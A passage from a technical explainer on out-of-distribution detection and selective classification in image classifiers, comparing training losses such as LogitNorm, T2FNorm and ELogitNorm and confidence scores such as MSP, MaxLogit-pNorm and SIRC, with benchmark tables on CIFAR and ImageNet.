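| Digit 1 | 94.1–97.6 | 86.7–96.9 | 67.0–94.8 | 65.7–86.6 | 58.1–88.7 |
| Digit 9 | 89.5–91.9 | 89.5–92.2 | 92.4–95.6 | 94.2–97.2 | 93.6–95.3 |
| Other digits | 86.7–97.9 | 83.8–98.0 | 95.2–99.5 | 96.7–99.8 | 97.7–99.6 |

Recognition of the digit 1 gets worse, as predicted, but the recognition rate for 9 is higher with all three kinds of outlier training than with cross-entropy alone, even though its vectors also become shorter under two of them. Shorter vectors therefore don't always make a class harder to recognize.

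The extra class does not fully protect the digit 1 either, since the digit's rate drops to 67.0% with the worst score. With the best score, the rate is 94.8%, well above what outlier exposure or Objectosphere achieves. This fits the idea that an extra class preserves information about the digit that only some scores can use.

The extra class also beat the other training methods on P2 with a different architecture, a Swin transformer, when combined with scores that take the feature norm into account. Outlier exposure and Objectosphere again did worse than ordinary training in some comparisons, though by less on the measures that don't depend on a chosen threshold.

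## Why does fixing the logit norm in training help?

The length of the logit vector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs in some networks and is misleading in others, so it matters how training shapes it. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced LogitNorm, which divides each logit vector by its own length before computing the cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of unfamiliar images that MSP accepts from 50% to 16%. LogitNorm applies the division only in the loss, so after training the detector uses the raw logits, whose length can still differ between familiar and unfamiliar images.

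### Longer logits, same answer

Wei and colleagues attribute overconfidence to the growth of the logit norm during training. When an image is already classified correctly, a longer logit vector lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing the predicted class, as a longer feature vector does. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average logit norm for CIFAR-10 pictures and for SVHN house numbers, which the network never saw in training. Both averages kept rising, and in the trained network they were 12.80 and 10.91. A logit vector of either length can put almost all the probability on one class. In one example, a familiar and an unfamiliar picture both had an MSP of 1.0.

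This explains why the network is overconfident, but not why it detects unfamiliar images poorly, since detection depends only on the order of the scores.

### The LogitNorm loss

For an image with logits z and correct class y, the LogitNorm loss is

L = −log [ exp(z_y / (t‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / (t‖z‖)) ]

where ‖z‖ is the logit norm and t is a fixed temperature. Every image's logit vector has length 1/t when it enters the softmax, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction. A training step and a test look like this:

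```
Training, for each batch of images x with labels y:
    z = network(x)                  # raw logits
    n = length of z + 0.0000001     # avoids division by zero
    p = softmax(z / (t * n))
    loss = average of -log p[y]
    update the weights to lower the loss

Testing, for each image x:
    z = network(x)
    label = class with the largest z
    score = largest entry of softmax(z)     # no division by n
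```

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues had already used this formula to improve classification. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0% to 77.8%.

The gradient shows how training with this loss differs from ordinary training. Write u for the direction z/‖z‖, q for the softmax of u/t, and y for the list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The chain rule gives

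gradient = [ (q − y) − ((q − y) · u) u ] / (t‖z‖)

The bracket takes q − y and subtracts the part that lies along u. What remains is at right angles to the logit vector, as it must be, since changing only the vector's length does not change the loss. The division by ‖z‖ means that doubling the logits halves the gradient. For the cat photograph, with t = 1:

| Loss | Cat | Dog | Horse | Dot product with the logits |
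|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 | −0.35 |
| LogitNorm | −0.063 | 0.092 | 0.066 | 0 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the negative dot product between the cross-entropy gradient and the logit vector means a small step lengthens that vector, whereas a small step under LogitNorm only changes its direction.

This holds for one image's logits in isolation, but training changes weights that all images share, so a step that turns one image's logit vector can lengthen or shorten another's. Weight decay also keeps shrinking the weights, and the LogitNorm loss does not offset this, because longer logits do not lower the loss. That may be why logit norms end up so small.

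LogitNorm also depends on the common offset, unlike cross-entropy. Adding 10 to each of the cat photograph's logits leaves the cross-entropy loss at 0.17 but raises the LogitNorm loss from 0.77 to 1.02 with t = 1. The offset makes the logit vector longer without widening the gaps between classes, so the gaps shrink when the loss divides by the length. The lowest possible loss occurs when the logits add up to zero, so LogitNorm pushes the offset of training images towards a particular value, which cross-entropy does not. LogitNorm's gradients for the three logits do not add up to zero, so the argument that plain gradient descent preserves the sum of the class weights no longer applies.

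### Why the temperature must be small

Normalization puts a floor under the loss. After the division, every logit lies between −1/t and 1/t. The most favourable case imaginable has the correct class at 1/t and the other K − 1 classes at −1/t, which would give the correct class a probability of 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−2/t)). The loss is therefore at least

log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−2/t))

With ten classes and t = 1, this is 0.797. Wei and colleagues derive this bound, but the true minimum is higher, because a vector of length 1/t with one entry at 1/t has no length left for the others. The best the network can do is make the correct logit large and all the others equal and slightly negative. The gap between them is then √(K / (K − 1)) / t, and the minimum loss is

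log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−√(K / (K − 1)) / t))

For ten classes, the two formulas give:

| t | Published bound | True minimum loss | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.797 | 1.420 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.739 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.045 | 96% |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.0002 | 99.98% |
| 0.04 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

At t = 1, even a perfect classifier could not give the correct class a probability above 24% in the loss. Its loss would stay high even on images it classifies as well as possible, which Wei and colleagues say makes training difficult. They used t = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, chosen from values between 0.001 and 0.05 by testing on Gaussian noise. The minimum possible loss rules out t = 1 but cannot explain a preference for 0.04 over 0.1, since it is negligible at both. Choosing t also takes a lot of compute, because each candidate value requires training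 another network.

### Results on CIFAR

The main experiment compares two Wide ResNets that differ only in the training loss and uses MSP as the score for both. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five runs, with familiar images as the positives.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10: LogitNorm | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | CIFAR-100: LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
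| Textures | 64.1 | 28.6 | 84.1 | 70.7 |
| SVHN | 50.3 | 8.0 | 79.1 | 46.0 |
| LSUN, cropped | 33.3 | 2.4 | 67.9 | 13.9 |
| LSUN, resized | 42.5 | 10.9 | 82.2 | 68.7 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 46.6 | 12.3 | 84.5 | 71.5 |
| Places365 | 60.2 | 31.6 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| *Mean* | 49.5 | 15.7 | 79.8 | 58.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 94.75% to 94.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.23% to 75.12% on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-34 and a DenseNet improved on CIFAR-10 by about as much as the Wide ResNet did. The gain on CIFAR-100 was less even. SVHN and the cropped LSUN scenes accounted for about two thirds of it, while the results on Places365 barely changed.

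MSP is a weak score for the cross-entropy network, so this comparison favors LogitNorm more than one with stronger scores would. The next table gives the mean FPR95 of four scores for networks trained with cross-entropy and with LogitNorm. GradNorm is a score computed from gradients.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.5 / 15.7 | 79.8 / 58.4 |
| ODIN | 40.3 / 13.0 | 70.7 / 58.1 |
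| Energy | 26.8 / 19.1 | 70.9 / 65.5 |
| GradNorm | 59.0 / 17.8 | 87.0 / 61.9 |

(The paper gives two slightly different means for MSP on CIFAR-100, 58.49% and 58.35%.)

If each network uses its best score, LogitNorm lowers FPR95 from 26.8% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.7% to 58.1% on CIFAR-100. These are still large improvements, but the reduction on CIFAR-10 is 14 percentage points instead of 34.

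LogitNorm also reverses the order of MSP and the energy score. Energy beats MSP by 23 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100 when the network is trained with cross-entropy, but MSP beats energy by 3 and 7 points when it is trained with LogitNorm. The reversal probably applies to MaxLogit too, although Wei and colleagues did not test it. The energy score at temperature T is T · log Σ exp(zₖ/T), which exceeds MaxLogit by at most T log K. They set T to 0.01 for the LogitNorm network on CIFAR-100, so the difference is below 0.05 and the energy score is almost the same as MaxLogit.

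Training has thus removed the disadvantage of softmax normalization on these datasets. One likely reason is that the logit vectors are now short enough for their length to strongly affect MSP. Another is that MSP cancels the common offset, which may vary between unfamiliar images because LogitNorm constrains it only on training images.

### What happens to the norms

The measured logit norms explain most of the puzzle. The table gives averages for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data. The FPR95 values are means over all six collections.

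| Training loss | Logit norm, CIFAR-10 | Logit norm, SVHN | Ratio | FPR95 with MSP | Highest MSP these norms allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 49.5 | above 0.999 for both |
| Logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 57.6 | 0.45 and 0.41 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 15.7 | 0.35 and 0.16 |

(The last column follows from the formula for the true minimum loss, with the logit norm in place of 1/t.)

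LogitNorm shortens all logit vectors, but it shortens those of unfamiliar images far more. With LogitNorm, a familiar image's logit vector is three times as long as a house-number image's, compared with 1.17 times under cross-entropy. Length therefore separates the two groups better after training, even though the loss ignores it.

The logit penalty is a more direct way to keep logits short. It adds λ‖z‖ to the standard cross-entropy loss. The penalty shortened the logits almost as much as LogitNorm did, but it shortened them equally for both groups, and detection AUROC fell from 91.6% to 73.3%. This result is evidence against the simplest explanation of LogitNorm, that it helps by preventing overconfidence. With an average logit norm of 1.90, the penalized network cannot be very confident about a typical image, yet it separated the two groups poorly.

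The penalty may not have had a fair test, however. Wei and colleagues set λ to 0.05. For a correctly classified image with logits in the best direction, the penalty and the cross-entropy loss would then balance at a logit norm of about 4.9, where the correct class has a probability of 95%. The measured norm was much lower, at 1.90, which suggests the network had not reached a good solution. This would fit their remark that training with the penalty is difficult and sometimes fails to converge. Kornblith and colleagues found that training on ImageNet worked well with a penalty on the *squared* norm, which raised accuracy to 77.7%, but they did not use it for detection.

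#### Why do unfamiliar logits become shorter?

Wei and colleagues leave a theory of why LogitNorm improves detection to future work. They explain why cross-entropy training increases the logit norm, but not why unfamiliar images end up with logit norms a third as large as those of familiar images once LogitNorm removes that pressure.

Logit normalization may help partly by making classes more compact. Zhang and Xiang found that the feature norm became a better detector as the spread within classes fell. Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average distance over all images. Logit normalization raised class separation from 0.35 to 0.52, but the squared logit penalty raised it further, to 0.60. If that penalty fails at detection as the unsquared one did, compactness can't explain LogitNorm's advantage.

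Sparse features are a more promising explanation. After ordinary training on ImageNet, 93% of the entries in an image's feature vector were non-zero, compared with under 25% after logit normalization. If only a few features respond to each familiar class, an unfamiliar object may activate hardly any of them. This would extend the familiarity hypothesis to LogitNorm, though none of these experiments measured both sparsity and detection on the same networks.

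The compactness can also make the features less useful for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained linear classifiers on their features for new datasets. With logit normalization, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.3% on food and from 60.3% to 45.4% on car models. The features had lost detail that was irrelevant to the ImageNet classes but useful elsewhere. When the whole network was fine-tuned on the new task, average accuracy fell by only one point.

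### Cosine losses and the length they discard

LogitNorm normalizes the logits, but one can also normalize the vectors that produce them. The cosine classifier that Zhang and Xiang used does this, so its loss does not depend on the lengths of the feature vector or the weight vectors. Generalized ODIN (GODIN), a method from 2020, divides the cosine by a second number that the network learns to compute from the features. At test time it uses the largest cosine as its score, which also does not depend on length.

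In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, GODIN had an FPR95 of 25.2% and LogitNorm had 15.7%. The results in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the extended version of the shared benchmark, are mixed. On unfamiliar images that differ strongly from the known classes, LogitNorm had the higher AUROC for ImageNet (91.5% against 85.5%) and GODIN for CIFAR-100 (85.7% against 81.5%).

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, tested more directly whether a detector needs the length. Their method, T2FNorm, divides the feature vector by its length and by t = 0.1 during training. It does the same when the network chooses a label. When it computes the detection score, it skips the division by length. They measured the norms for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, given here for familiar and then unfamiliar images:

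| Training | Feature norm | Logit norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 / 5.43 | 10.25 / 8.22 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 / 0.69 | 1.98 / 0.80 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 / 0.15 | 1.02 / 0.18 |

The LogitNorm row confirms the earlier finding on a different architecture. T2FNorm separates the groups even more, with feature vectors six times as long for familiar inputs as for unfamiliar ones. With MSP as the score, FPR95 was 53.4% for cross-entropy, 22.1% for LogitNorm and 19.7% for T2FNorm.

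Normalizing the features when computing the score, as well as in training, raised the T2FNorm network's FPR95 from 19.7% to 48.7%. This erased 29 of the 34 points that T2FNorm had gained over cross-entropy. The network and its labels were the same, so the whole difference came from the length of the feature vector. This is the clearest evidence that the method works because the score uses a length that the loss did not depend on.

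#### When LogitNorm makes a score worse

Regmi and colleagues also found that LogitNorm can harm the energy score. On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with LogitNorm raised the score's FPR95 from 34.5% to 55.3% averaged over three architectures, and from 30.3% to 73.9% on a DenseNet. In the original experiments, LogitNorm had improved the energy score.

The temperature probably explains the conflict. Wei and colleagues had lowered it to 0.1 for the energy score on CIFAR-10, whereas Regmi and colleagues describe their energy score as free of parameters, which normally means a temperature of 1. Take two logit vectors with ten classes, both in the best direction, with lengths of 1.98 and 0.80:

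| Temperature | Energy, length 1.98 | Energy, length 0.80 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 0.76 | 1.12 |

At a temperature of 1, the nine small logits contribute more to the sum than the largest one, so the score depends mostly on the general level of the logits. An offset of 0.3 can then hide the difference between the two vectors. Lowering the temperature makes the difference about four times as large. A score designed for logits with a norm above 10 may therefore need a different temperature to work on a LogitNorm network.

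### The cost in calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean MSP and accuracy across groups of images with similar MSP, weighted by group size.

| Training data and loss | ECE, raw logits | ECE, after temperature scaling |
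|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 3.20% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | 66.95% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 11.69% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100, LogitNorm | 70.45% | 1.67% |

LogitNorm's raw probabilities are far too low. If the network is underconfident throughout, an accuracy of 94.7% and an ECE of 67% imply an average MSP of about 28%. This fits the measured norm of 1.48, which allows an MSP of at most 35%. A system that rejects predictions with a probability below 50% would therefore reject most familiar images.

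Temperature scaling corrects this miscalibration by dividing all logits by one number, chosen on held-out familiar images. LogitNorm's ECE is then slightly lower than cross-entropy's. However, the scaling can change the order of the MSPs, so a detection result for the raw logits may not hold for the calibrated ones. Wei and colleagues report the improvements in detection and calibration separately.

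### ImageNet and similar classes

The original study used only small images, and most of its unfamiliar images were scenes, textures or house numbers. Later tests have covered ImageNet and unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones. The benchmark calls these harder cases near-OOD, which for ImageNet includes the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. It calls more distinct cases far-OOD, which for ImageNet includes textures.

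Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare cross-entropy, LogitNorm and ELogitNorm, their successor to LogitNorm, in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*. The table gives the AUROC of MSP in percent, near-OOD first and far-OOD second. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Familiar data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 92.3 / 96.7 | 92.9 / 96.7 |
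| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 79.7 / 84.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.7 / 93.0 | 83.1 / 93.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0 / 85.2 | 74.6 / 91.5 | 76.9 / 93.2 |

LogitNorm improves far-OOD detection on all four datasets, including by six points on the full ImageNet. It improves near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10 and does slightly worse than cross-entropy on the other three. On ImageNet, AUROC drops most on the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, from 72.1% to 67.5%. Objects in these classes share many features with known classes, so they may produce long logit vectors under either training loss.

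LogitNorm also reduced accuracy somewhat more in this comparison. With ResNet-18 networks and the shorter training schedule, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet-200.

#### Two kinds of feature collapse

Ding and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to two forms of feature collapse. In dimensional collapse, the feature vectors vary along only a few directions. They find that after LogitNorm training, several singular values of the features' covariance are close to zero, which means the features barely vary in the corresponding directions. In origin collapse, the feature vectors of unfamiliar images gather near zero. They argue that LogitNorm encourages this because the logit norm is roughly proportional to the feature norm, so dividing by it amounts to dividing by the distance from the origin.

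The evidence for dimensional collapse is stronger, and it agrees with the loss of detail that Kornblith and colleagues found. The argument about the origin has a gap, because the LogitNorm loss stays the same when the logits get shorter and so does not reward the network for moving towards the origin. Also, MSP can detect unfamiliar images on a LogitNorm network only if their vectors are short.

The proportionality between the logit norm and the feature norm is also an observation and does not hold in general. The paper's proof gives a lower bound on the logit norm as a multiple of the feature norm, but with 512 features and 10 classes, many long feature vectors leave every logit equal to its bias. The two norms do move together in the networks that Ding and colleagues measured.

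#### Distance to the boundaries

ELogitNorm replaces the division by t‖z‖ with a division by the average distance to the decision boundaries. The boundary between two classes consists of the feature vectors that give both the same logit. If the network predicts class c, the distance from the feature vector h to the boundary with class i is

|z_c − zᵢ| / ‖w_c − wᵢ‖

and the divisor D is the average of this over all other classes. For the cat photograph, the distance is 2 / 1 = 2 to the dog boundary and 3 / 1.58 = 1.90 to the horse boundary, so D = 1.95. The logits (4, 2, 1) become (2.05, 1.03, 0.51), and the cat's probability in the loss is 0.64.

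Without biases, doubling the feature vector doubles both the logits and D, so the ELogitNorm loss also doesn't depend on the feature norm. ELogitNorm differs from LogitNorm in two ways. D depends only on differences between logits, so adding a common offset does not change the loss. Doubling all the class weights doubles the logits but leaves D unchanged, so training can sharpen the probabilities by enlarging the weights, within the limits set by weight decay. The scale of the weights replaces the temperature t, so the method has no t to tune.

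With MSP, ELogitNorm recovers most of the near-OOD losses and usually improves on LogitNorm's far-OOD results. Its accuracy is close to cross-entropy's, and 0.5 points higher on ImageNet-200 after 200 epochs. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 is 1.8% when it applies its own division at test time, but 26.7% with raw logits.

The picture is less favourable with other scores. The paper's supplement claims consistent gains on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, but its own tables show many near-OOD losses. SCALE, a score that rescales the features before computing the logits, drops from 84.8% to 80.8% on ImageNet-200. If each network uses the best of the six scores in those tables, the AUROC figures are:

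| Familiar data | Near-OOD: cross-entropy | Near-OOD: ELogitNorm | Far-OOD: cross-entropy | Far-OOD: ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 94.5 | 96.1 |

Changing the loss then gains two or three points on clearly different images and loses one or two on similar ones.

In a reply to reviewers, Ding and colleagues reported a harder test in which the familiar images also included blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet-200 classes. With LogitNorm, the far-OOD AUROC of MSP fell from 93.0% in the ordinary test to 72.4%, and the near-OOD AUROC was 51.9%, barely above chance. With cross-entropy training, the corresponding figures in the harder test were 66.1% and 54.4%. Images of known classes can therefore also score low after LogitNorm training,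 and a detector with a fixed threshold would reject many that are blurred or drawn.

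## Does a high logit also mean a correct answer?

LogitNorm and most of the scores discussed so far are designed to reject unfamiliar pictures. A classifier may also need to abstain on a familiar picture when two known classes seem about equally likely. These goals can conflict. For the logits A = (10, 9.8, 0) from the earlier comparison, MaxLogit is 10, so a detector with a threshold of 8 accepts the picture, but MSP is 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 rejects it.

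The right detector depends on its purpose. The picture strongly matches two known classes, so its content is probably familiar. But if the probabilities are accurate, the label has a 45% chance of being wrong. MaxLogit does not penalize near-ties, which helps it accept photographs of similar dog breeds, but it also accepts many that are labeled with the wrong breed.

### Counting wrong labels

OSCR, the area under the open-set classification rate curve, measures how well a system both labels known pictures correctly and rejects unknown ones. The curve plots the share of known pictures that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown pictures it accepts.

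The area under the OSCR curve equals the chance that the classifier labels a random known picture correctly and scores it higher than a random unknown picture. Suppose that three known pictures score 9, 7 and 5, that the classifier mislabels the second, and that two unknown pictures score 6 and 4. The known picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. It both scores higher and has the correct label in three of the six, so the area under the OSCR curve is 50%. This area cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, which is 67% here.

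Vaze and colleagues report both measures for their simplest TinyImageNet network, which labelled 64.3% of the known pictures correctly:

| Score | AUROC | OSCR | AUROC minus OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.9 | 51.4 | 17.5 |
| MaxLogit | 69.6 | 50.7 | 18.9 |

MaxLogit raises AUROC by 0.7 points and lowers OSCR by the same amount. The last column gives the chance that the model misclassifies a known picture but still scores it higher than an unknown one. That chance rises by 1.4 points, so the whole gain in AUROC comes from misclassified pictures, which a user would prefer to reject.

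Vaze and colleagues suggest that MSP has the higher OSCR because softmax cancels the effect of the feature norm, which makes the scores easier to separate. The last column allows a simpler explanation, that MSP gives lower scores to pictures the network mislabels. The differences are small, and training has a much larger effect. The improved recipe raised MaxLogit's OSCR from 50.7% to 74.3%.

The same pattern appears on the hardest ImageNet protocol that van den Bergh and colleagues used. For an ordinary network, MaxLogit had a higher AUROC than MSP but a slightly lower OSCR.

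*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains why a better OOD detector can be worse at avoiding wrong answers. It divides inputs into familiar pictures that the model labels correctly, familiar pictures that it labels wrongly, and unfamiliar pictures. A score does better on an OOD test when it moves the wrongly labelled pictures closer to the correctly labelled ones, because both are familiar, but a user who wants correct answers needs the score to move them further apart.

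One study tested the energy score on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nature photographs from iNaturalist as unfamiliar inputs. Energy was better than MSP at OOD detection, but no better at separating unfamiliar pictures from correctly classified ones. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to misclassified pictures from the 200 classes.

### Selective classification

Selective classification is the task of answering only when the label is likely to be correct. The standard version uses only familiar inputs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs. Raising the score threshold for answering lowers coverage and should lower selective risk.

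A common summary is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. Suppose a score ranks five answers from most to least confident as right, right, right, wrong, right. As coverage grows from one answer to five, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/5, which average 0.09. A perfect ranking would put the wrong answer last and average 0.04. A random ranking would average 0.20, the overall error rate.

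In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) rescale AURC to a normalized AURC (NAURC), which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The ranking in the example has an NAURC of (0.09 − 0.04) / (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.31. NAURC allows comparisons between classifiers with different error rates.

If the softmax probabilities are exactly right, MSP is the probability that the label is correct, and no other score can rank the answers better. Real networks' probabilities aren't guaranteed to be right, and MSP ranks the answers of some accurate networks badly. The error rate of EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large image classifier, stayed above 5% even when it classified only the pictures with the highest MSP.

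Cattelan and Silva tested scores computed from the logits on 84 trained ImageNet classifiers. Raw MaxLogit did not improve NAURC by more than 0.01 on any of them. The table shows two of the networks, with AUROC (in percent) here measuring how well the score separates correct from incorrect labels:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL (NAURC / AUROC) | VGG16 (NAURC / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 / 77.3 | 0.184 / 86.6 |
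| MaxLogit | 0.768 / 63.5 | 0.338 / 78.8 |
| MSP with tuned temperature | 0.196 / 86.1 | 0.184 / 86.6 |
| MaxLogit-pNorm | 0.169 / 87.4 | 0.202 / 85.5 |

### MaxLogit-pNorm

The last row is Cattelan and Silva's own score. It subtracts the mean z̄ from every logit, then divides the largest result by the p-norm of the whole list:

score = (z_max − z̄) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the denominator is the ordinary length of the centred logit vector. A larger p gives more weight to the largest entries. The network doesn't change, and p is the only number to tune.

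Cattelan and Silva expected the division to help by reducing overconfidence, but their results contradicted this. The networks that improved most were *underconfident*. One way this happens is that a network gives too much probability to a long tail of irrelevant classes. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 classes, in which every logit below the top two is zero:

| Picture | Top two logits | MSP | MaxLogit | MSP at T = 0.25 | MaxLogit-pNorm, p = 4 |
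|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 6, 1 | 0.29 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Close contest | 7.5, 6.5 | 0.52 | 7.5 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

MSP and MaxLogit both score the close contest higher than the clear winner. MSP is low for the clear winner because the 998 zero logits add 998 to the softmax denominator, more than twice the e⁶ = 403 from the winning logit. MaxLogit-pNorm scores the clear winner higher because logits near the mean add almost nothing to the norm when raised to the fourth power, while the close contest's runner-up at 6.5 still adds substantially.

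Lowering the softmax temperature has a similar effect, and the two methods are closely related:

MSP at temperature T = [exp(z_max) / (Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)^(1/T))^T]^(1/T)

The expression in square brackets is the largest exponentiated logit divided by the p-norm of all the exponentiated logits, with p = 1/T. Tuning the temperature therefore means choosing p. MaxLogit-pNorm uses the centred logits instead, without exponentiating them. In an EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th or lower had a combined weight in the MSP formula about twice that of the second-ranked class. With the tuned temperature or MaxLogit-pNorm, their combined weight was less than 3% of the second-ranked class's.

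The improvement in NAURC depends on p. Averaged over the 84 networks, it was 0.015 with p = 2, 0.068 with p = 5, and 0.069 when Cattelan and Silva tuned p for each network. Tuning the temperature of MSP instead gave an improvement of 0.058.

#### When to keep MSP

MaxLogit-pNorm improved 58 of the 84 networks by more than 0.01. For the other 26, including VGG16, Cattelan and Silva recommend falling back to MSP. To decide, users compare the two scores on labelled held-out images and keep MSP unless MaxLogit-pNorm is clearly better. The averages above count any loss as zero, which assumes that users always choose the better score this way.

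Tuning on fewer than 500 labelled images gave almost the full benefit on ImageNet. With the new score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached the 2% error rate while classifying 55% of the images. After the repair, a network's accuracy almost completely determined how well it did at selective classification.

The benefit also held for pictures corrupted by effects such as blur or noise. A ResNet-50 classified 80.8% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but 58.9% at the second of five levels of corruption. By declining to answer when its confidence score was low, it could get back to 80.8% accuracy on the corrupted pictures while answering 52.3% of them with MSP and 58.6% with MaxLogit-pNorm.

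Cattelan and Silva have not established why some networks are underconfident. They suspect training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels.

#### Is it still a max-logit score?

MaxLogit-pNorm subtracts the mean logit, which removes the common offset that raw MaxLogit keeps and softmax discards. It then divides by the norm, which removes the overall scale, so doubling all the logits leaves the score unchanged. One can compute the same score from the softmax probabilities alone, by centring their logarithms and dividing by the norm. Its success is therefore evidence that it summarizes the probabilities better, not that the information softmax discards is useful.

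The same experiments support the earlier argument that the logits of many networks add up to nearly a constant. In most of the networks where MaxLogit-pNorm helped, the average logit over the test set was already close to zero. Without centring, the average improvement fell only from 0.0686 to 0.0683, although a few networks whose average logit was not close to zero needed it.

### Combining two scores

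One could try to keep MSP's ability to find wrong answers and add a second score for unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis do this with Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC):

C = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−b(S − a)))

Here S is a second score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, such as the sum of the absolute values of the features. They set a to three standard deviations below the average of S on familiar data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. If S averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2, then a = 14 and b = 0.5:

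| Picture | MSP | S | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 0.90 | 20 | −0.10 |
| Familiar, doubtful | 0.50 | 22 | −0.51 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.90 | 10 | −0.84 |
| Unfamiliar, very high MSP | 0.999 | 10 | −0.01 |

For typical values of S, the exponential is close to zero and SIRC ranks pictures almost exactly as MSP does. When S is very low, the exponential is large and increases the remaining doubt, so the third picture gets a low score. Adding the two scores instead would let differences in S among familiar pictures change MSP's ranking.

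The last row shows a weakness of SIRC. When MSP is almost 1, the doubt that SIRC multiplies is almost zero, so it accepts the unfamiliar picture. The 2026 proposal by Li and colleagues, which gives each question its own score and threshold, could still reject the picture because S alone would be too low.

### Training on typical and atypical pictures

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) changes the training instead. It starts from the idea that some training pictures fit their labels poorly. In its example, a picture of a human body with a horse's head has the label "horse", and ordinary training pushes the network towards near-certainty that it is one. The method, abbreviated TAL, works as follows:

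- It stores the mean and variance of the features for up to 20,000 recent, correctly classified training pictures.
- It compares each new training picture with the closest stored entry and converts the distance into a typicalness τ between 0 and 1.
- Like LogitNorm, it gives the logit vector a set length in the loss, but the length is 10 for the most typical pictures and 100 for the least typical.
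- It adds this loss, weighted by τ, to ordinary cross-entropy, weighted by 1 − τ.

A logit vector of length 10 must point closely towards the correct class to give a low loss, while at length 100 a rough direction is enough, so atypical pictures have less influence on the direction. At test time, TAL's score is a cosine that depends on the direction of the logits and not on their length.

The paper compares several methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the table of AUROC values, "Wrong labels" covers only familiar pictures, and "Both" means separating correctly labelled pictures from all others. The unfamiliar pictures come from Textures or from WILDS, a collection for studying changes in data.

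| Method | Wrong labels | Textures: unfamiliar | Textures: both | WILDS: unfamiliar | WILDS: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.2 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| MaxLogit | 77.3 | 90.6 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 90.7 |
| SIRC | 86.1 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| TAL | 87.1 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 94.3 | 92.9 |

MaxLogit is better than MSP at finding unfamiliar pictures but nine points worse at finding wrong labels. SIRC finds wrong labels almost as well as MSP and is about one point better on unfamiliar pictures. TAL does best on the combined task, though on Textures it leads MaxLogit by only 0.2 points.

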